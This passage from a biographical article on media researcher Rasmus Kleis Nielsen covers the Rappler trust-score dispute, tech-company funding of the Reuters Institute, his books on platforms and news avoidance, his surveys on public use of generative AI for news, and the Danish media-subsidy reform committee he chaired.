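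Ressa did not think better warnings would solve the problem. She had told the institute in July 2022 that "the flaw is in the study itself", according to Index on Censorship's *Maria Ressa* (2023). She argued that the research did not fully account for government disinformation campaigns or the influence of technology platforms. If a campaign persuades people to distrust a news site, the survey records that distrust, and the campaigners can then quote the result with Oxford's name attached. The 2023 list also included SMNI, a broadcaster that Rappler accused of spreading propaganda against Ressa and other journalists. Rappler came last, so SMNI must have scored higher. Branko Brkic, editor of South Africa's *Daily Maverick*, shared her concerns and said the study failed to separate real journalism from misinformation in his country.

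The institute apologised for the abuse and kept the scores. In *How we approached the Digital News Report 2023*, Nielsen wrote that Oxford's research ethics committee had reviewed the approach, and that the institute had consulted its country partners and its advisory board, which included editors from India, Pakistan and Venezuela. The institute had also changed how it presented the scores, added more prominent disclaimers and put each country's press freedom ranking on its page. But the university's code on research integrity forbade leaving out inconvenient data. State-controlled broadcasters and partisan outlets had also demanded that the institute drop their scores, and it had always refused. Nielsen valued the scores partly because they showed that many such outlets reach large audiences who do not trust them.

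Nielsen and Ressa both thought attacks on Rappler had lowered its score, and neither claimed that the score measured the quality of its journalism. They disagreed over whether researchers should publish an accurate figure when they know that people will use it against journalists at risk. Chua (2026), in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, reported that trust in news in the Philippines had since dropped by ten points in one year, and named sustained attacks on the media among the causes.

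Nielsen's argument about consistency is strong, because an institute that withheld scores for outlets it admired would find it hard to refuse the others. The integrity code is less decisive than he implied, because it forbids hiding results but lets the institute choose which brands to ask about and whether to ask about individual brands at all. The institute could have dropped the question in every country where the state harasses journalists, and it would not have concealed anything it had collected. But it would have lost its evidence on state broadcasters in the places where that evidence is most useful.

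### Money from technology companies

The institute's core funding comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, but it also takes money from companies whose influence on news it studies. According to its last annual report under Nielsen, the Google News Initiative was the main sponsor of the 2024 Digital News Report, and additional sponsors included YouTube, the BBC and the British regulator Ofcom. Google funded a report on paying for news, and Meta funded one on building trust. Technology companies also have seats on the advisory board.

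Index on Censorship put Google's funding of the survey at nearly £5 million over three years. If that is right, Google gave about £1.7 million a year, more than a third of the £4.5 million annual income the institute later reported. Index did not identify any finding that Google had influenced. In his reply to Ressa, Nielsen defended the survey's methods and the institute's independence from the media it covers, but did not mention Google.

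Critics had raised the same issue over the European expert group. In 2019 the reporting team Investigate Europe published claims by insiders that Google and Facebook had pressed the group to soften its recommendations. Monique Goyens, a consumer advocate in the group, had wanted the Commission to examine whether Facebook's business model helped spread misinformation. The Columbia Journalism Review reported an anonymous source's claim that a Facebook executive then threatened to end the company's support for journalistic and academic projects. Another member said Google did not have to fight hard because it "had some allies at the table". The article mentioned Google's funding of the Digital News Report and named two fact-checking organisations whose leaders had joined Nielsen in signing the defence of the group's report.

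The alleged threat rests on one unnamed source, and the published accounts do not show that Nielsen changed his position because of it. His caution about regulation was consistent with how he had treated weak evidence for years. Even so, the conflict of interest was real. In their defence of the report, he and his co-signatories urged that fact-checking and media literacy projects be kept free of interference from technology companies, which might use them for public relations. They gave their job titles but did not mention that any of their organisations took money from these companies.

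## Research with collaborators and the return to Copenhagen

One of Nielsen's main books is about companies that helped to fund the Reuters Institute. *The Power of Platforms* (2022), which he wrote with Sarah Anne Ganter, examines how news publishers deal with Google, Facebook and their smaller competitors. Ganter had worked with him at the institute and later moved to Simon Fraser University in Canada.

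### Publishers and the power of platforms

Nielsen and Ganter describe platform power as something that grows out of usefulness. People and organisations join a platform because it offers them something they want, and the more of them join, the harder it becomes for the rest to stay away. They distinguish five forms of this power:

- setting standards that others must meet, such as the technical format of a news page
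- making and breaking connections, for instance by changing how a feed ranks news
- acting automatically on a scale no editor could match
- knowing far more about users and publishers than they know about the platform
- operating across domains, so that strength in search can support a business in advertising

In his earlier work on gatekeeping, Nielsen asked how platforms select the information that reaches people. The new definition also covers the conditions publishers have to work under. One example of breaking a connection came in August 2023, when Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law.

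The two relied mainly on interviews with people at publishers and technology companies. An earlier article of theirs, "Dealing with digital intermediaries", closely examined a single news organisation. Its staff saw immediate opportunities in working with platforms, but worried about becoming dependent on them in the long run. They carried on partly because they feared missing out, and partly because they found it hard to judge whether the benefits outweighed the risks. They also felt that the platforms mattered far more to them than they did to the platforms.

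This largely explains why publishers work with companies they fear. A publisher that leaves a platform loses readers at once, possibly to its rivals, and barely affects the platform. The harm from dependence comes later and falls on the whole industry. Each publisher can therefore have good reasons to cooperate even if doing so weakens publishers as a group.

The media scholar Efrat Nechushtai had described a bleaker possibility in 2018, which she called infrastructural capture. A news organisation that cannot operate without a company's services is badly placed to scrutinise that company, even if nobody at the company interferes. If she is right, publishers had less choice than Nielsen and Ganter's account suggests. Interviews are a weak test of this, because managers have reason to present dependence as strategy. The degree of choice probably varies a good deal, since a newspaper with many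 paying subscribers can hold back from Facebook, while one that relies on advertising often cannot.

### People who use almost no news

Nielsen studied people who used hardly any news, even though platforms had made it easier to find than ever. He worked with Benjamin Toff, a former Reuters Institute researcher who moved to the University of Minnesota, and Ruth Palmer of IE University in Spain, whom he had known since his Columbia days. Their book, *Avoiding the News*, came out at the end of 2023.

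They were interested in consistent avoiders, people who use almost no news, which surveys typically define as less than once a month. Consistent avoiders are a small minority in most countries. Occasional avoidance is far more common. In the 2024 Digital News Report, about four in ten people said they sometimes or often avoided the news. Many of those people follow the news closely but skip coverage of a particular war or election because it upsets them. An editor might win them back with different coverage, but consistent avoiders may never see it.

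Nielsen and his collaborators interviewed about a hundred people in Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, and used survey data to see how common news avoidance was and among whom. Interviewees said that news was depressing, untrustworthy or irrelevant to their lives, or that they had no time for it. Many regular news users say the same, so these complaints cannot fully explain why people avoid news.

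Toff, Palmer and Nielsen trace the difference to identities, ideologies and infrastructures. Identity covers whether people grew up around others who followed the news and saw it as meant for people like them. Ideology includes their beliefs about politics and whether taking part in it is any use. Infrastructures are the habits, devices and platforms through which news does or does not reach people each day. Having friends who talk about the news gives people a reason to put up with its unpleasant parts, and those whose friends never mention it get little in return for the effort.

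News avoidance is most common among disadvantaged people, young people and women. The authors warn that this pattern could reinforce itself, because publishers who need subscribers will cater to the privileged audiences they already have. Interviews with a hundred people cannot show how much each cause contributes, or whether a lack of news-reading friends leads to avoidance or results from it. They are better for showing how the reasons combine in one person's life, and months in campaign offices had given *Ground Wars* a similar kind of detail.

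"I Just Google It" (2018), by Toff and Nielsen, drew on 43 of the British interviews. The interviewees mostly did not feel uninformed. Some said that important news would find them, others that they could look information up if they ever needed it. Some also said they did not know what to believe. They treated information as something to get when they had a question. Many people would soon use chatbots the same way, which made the article useful for that later subject.

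*The Power of Platforms* was runner-up for the International Communication Association's 2024 journalism studies book award, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center. *Avoiding the News* won the 2025 Hazel Gaudet-Erskine Best Book Award from the *International Journal of Press/Politics*, which Nielsen had once edited. The library magazine *Choice*, where he had no such connection, also named the book an outstanding academic title.

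### Three surveys on generative AI

In 2024 Nielsen began measuring how the public uses generative AI. For *What does the public think of generative AI in news?* (2024), he and Richard Fletcher, a survey specialist at the Reuters Institute, surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. ChatGPT was the best-known product, but few people used it often. Respondents expected AI to make news cheaper to produce and more up to date, but less trustworthy and less transparent. In a short post of the same title, Nielsen (2024) stressed that many people did not trust news media to use AI responsibly, and trusted social media companies even less.

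Felix Simon, who studies AI in journalism at the institute, joined them for the second survey in 2025 and the third in 2026. They added Australia, Finland and Norway to the 2026 survey. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), an online summary of the report. The figures below show the share of respondents who said they used AI in each way.

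| Use of generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any standalone tool, weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Any standalone tool, daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| To get information, weekly | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To get news, weekly | 3% | 6% | 9% |

News is still a small part of AI use, although its share has tripled. People mostly use AI to research a topic, get advice or answer a factual question. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that 64 per cent said a main reason they used AI was to get answers faster and more easily, while only 21 per cent said it was more reliable than other sources.

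Many people also come across AI without looking for it. In 2026, 57 per cent had seen an AI-generated answer or summary from a search engine in the past week. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the average was 54 per cent, but in France it was 29 per cent because Google had not yet launched its AI summaries there. This suggests that people's exposure to AI depends heavily on when technology companies launch their products, which is close to what Nielsen and Ganter meant by platform power.

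Attitudes to AI in newsrooms have barely changed. In both 2025 and 2026, only 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. With some human oversight, the figure was 21 per cent in 2025 and 19 per cent in 2026, a difference the authors would consider too small to be meaningful. Comfort with news made entirely by people rose from 58 per cent in 2024 to 62 per cent in 2025 and 67 per cent in 2026, though the three added countries may explain part of the last increase.

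People reject AI-made news while more and more of them ask chatbots about the news. A reader can want a quick answer from a machine and still expect a newspaper to employ reporters. Of those who used AI for news in 2026, 72 per cent trusted the answers, but they are a self-selected 9 per cent, and people who distrust chatbots have mostly stayed away. In 2025 only a third of respondents thought journalists routinely checked AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57 per cent among people who strongly trusted the news and 19 per cent among those who strongly distrusted it. Publishers that are already distrusted will therefore find it harder to persuade readers that they use AI carefully.

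The samples, like the Digital News Report's, leave out people who are offline. This matters more here because hardly anyone offline uses ChatGPT, so "half the population" is somewhat too high. Still, only a very large error could cancel a rise from 18 to 51 per cent in two years. Self-reports are less reliable on details. In 2025 a third of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, but the authors warned that actual behaviour might differ.

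### What Nielsen concludes about AI and news

In the 2025 report, Nielsen and his co-authors complained of "unsubstantiated hype" about AI's performance and adoption, but calculated that its use was growing roughly three times as fast as internet use had at first. In a LinkedIn comment on the 2026 results, quoted by Simon, he said that AI is taking business from search engines as well as news sites. People who use AI for information said they now used both less, and the drop was larger for search. If that continues, the companies whose power he and Ganter described could be vulnerable too.

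The survey only partly supports this, because it relies on what AI users say about their own habits, and people are poor judges of how much they have cut back on something. Google also puts AI answers in its search results and offers a chatbot, Gemini, so a user who searches less may still be using Google.

A decline in search is not good news for publishers either. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, summarises Simon's worry that AI answers make it harder for publishers to be discovered, get credit, collect data and earn money. A search engine that lists links sends at least some readers on to the publisher, but a chatbot that answers the question may send none, which removes much of publishers' original reason for cooperating with platforms.

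*Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, an essay the Reuters Institute published on its website, takes a gloomier view. It accepts that chatbots are wonderfully convenient but predicts that they will make the truth much harder to reach and starve many of the institutions that produce the facts they depend on. The essay is not a reply to Nielsen, and his surveys cannot refute it, because they measure how many people use and trust AI answers, not whether the answers are right. His finding that people choose AI for speed more than reliability gives the first prediction some support. The second depends on whether news organisations can find other ways to pay for reporting, a problem Nielsen was by then working on for the Danish government.

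### Copenhagen

Nielsen became a professor in the University of Copenhagen's Department of Communication in October 2024. In *New job at the University of Copenhagen*, he wrote that he had lived abroad for most of his adult life but had always thought of himself as Danish, and felt privileged to have a country he could happily return to. He also liked the department's mix of communication scholars, media researchers and computer scientists, and the university's commitment to basic research.

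He remains connected to Oxford as a Senior Research Associate at the Reuters Institute, where he still works on AI, leadership training and the Digital News Report. The two universities commissioned the 2025 AI survey together. Oxford's politics department, DPIR (2026), lists him as one of the 2026 Digital News Report's six authors, and he wrote its chapter on how audiences think about impartiality. He is also a faculty affiliate of the Shorenstein Center, Harvard's research centre on media and politics, and an associate fellow of Green Templeton College, Oxford.

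His main project in Copenhagen reverses the question of his book with Ganter. In "Power over Platforms?", a three-year study funded by the Danish National Research Foundation, he asks who manages to influence the platforms without great wealth or the power to make laws. With two postdoctoral researchers, he set out to study civil society groups, professional associations and companies from other industries. They would compare attempts in the United States, Britain and the European Union to change platforms' rules on content moderation, privacy and the use of generative AI for political information. Nielsen hypothesizes that such groups sometimes succeed. Testing this will be difficult, because a company may credit campaigners with a decision it had already made.

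At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, Nielsen also addressed the European debate about replacing American platforms. He argued that people who object to dependence on big, commercial, American companies have to decide whether their objection is to the companies' size, profit motive or nationality. If it is to their nationality, Europe can build its own giants, but he doubted that a large European corporation would behave very differently. Anyone worried about size could already use decentralised services such as Mastodon, and he took politicians' failure to do so as a sign that size was not their real concern. Those who object to the profit motive could fund public alternatives. He said Europe already spends about €40 billion a year on public service media and could afford a similar sum for these alternatives, but somebody would have to decide who makes the rules for what people may post.

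### Reforming Danish media subsidies

In 2021 Nielsen had presented Denmark's support for private news media as an example to other governments. Three years later the Danish government asked him to chair a committee on how to modernise it. The culture ministry (Kulturministeriet) set out the committee's terms of reference in *Kommissorium for udvalg om fremtidens mediestøtte* (2024), dated June 2024, when newsrooms across the country were laying off staff. The committee (Udvalg om fremtidens mediestøtte) had 11 members and met 13 times between September 2024 and October 2025. Its report, *Mediestøtte for borgerne* (2025), or "Media subsidies for citizens", came out at the end of that October.

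Denmark was spending 541.5 million kroner a year, about €73 million, on direct support for written media. An outlet could qualify for the main scheme only if it had at least three paid full-time editorial posts or their equivalent, covered a broad range of subjects, and published at least a third of its content as text. Weeklies and magazines had separate schemes with their own rules. The committee proposed a single scheme for any independent outlet whose main purpose is news and public debate, so that a podcast could qualify on the same terms as a newspaper. The staffing requirement would be two editorial posts, including that of a responsible editor.

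The subsidy would still depend on an outlet's journalism costs, a category the committee widened to include digital staff and training. No outlet could receive more than 35 per cent of its eligible costs, so that it would have to earn most of its income from readers and advertisers. A single title could receive at most 12.5 million kroner, or 18.75 million for local and independently owned titles. When dividing up the money, officials would also multiply the costs of local outlets, independently owned outlets and the first title in any media group by 1.5. A local paper with eligible costs of 10 million kroner would count as if it had spent 15 million, but could still receive no more than 3.5 million.

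Since total support would stay much the same, some outlets would lose money. The committee expected clear gains for local and specialist media and little change for the large national papers. Smaller national dailies would receive less, and support for weeklies would fall sharply because many weeklies owned by large groups have too few journalists to qualify. The committee asked for about 100 million kroner in new funding over three years to soften the change.

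The committee deliberately set no quotas for subject matter, reasoning that serious news outlets have their own interest in covering public affairs. This keeps officials out of editorial decisions. It does not resolve a 2024 complaint by a government expert group on business subsidies that the system might support weaker media at the expense of better ones. Paying according to editorial costs rewards outlets for employing journalists, which is easier to check than the quality of their journalism.

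The committee also rejected tax deductions for news subscriptions, partly because they would favour people who were already better off. Nielsen's international working group had recommended tax relief of this general kind in 2021.

Danske Medier's *Medieudspil 2026* (2026), a set of proposals from the Danish publishers' association, calls for reform to start from the report. The association's chair and chief executive had both sat on the committee, so the endorsement is less independent than it looks. In his article on "frozen" subsidies, Nielsen had blamed established publishers for protecting their privileges, and politicians for taking little interest. The publishers' support fits that account fairly well, because the largest national papers would keep roughly what they have, although groups that own many weeklies would not.

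Nielsen wrote more favourably about the politicians, saying that members of parliament from across the political spectrum had asked more questions at a 2026 hearing than the experts had time to answer. The decision is theirs, and the committee left them to set the exact limits and the extra weight for local media. Nielsen has also discussed the model with officials, publishers and journalists from Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom.

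He has since joined a two-year Council of Europe expert committee on media regulators. Most of these regulators date from the age of broadcasting, and he wants to adapt their powers to online platforms. He also wants to limit the damage they could do under would-be autocrats, who often try to take them over.
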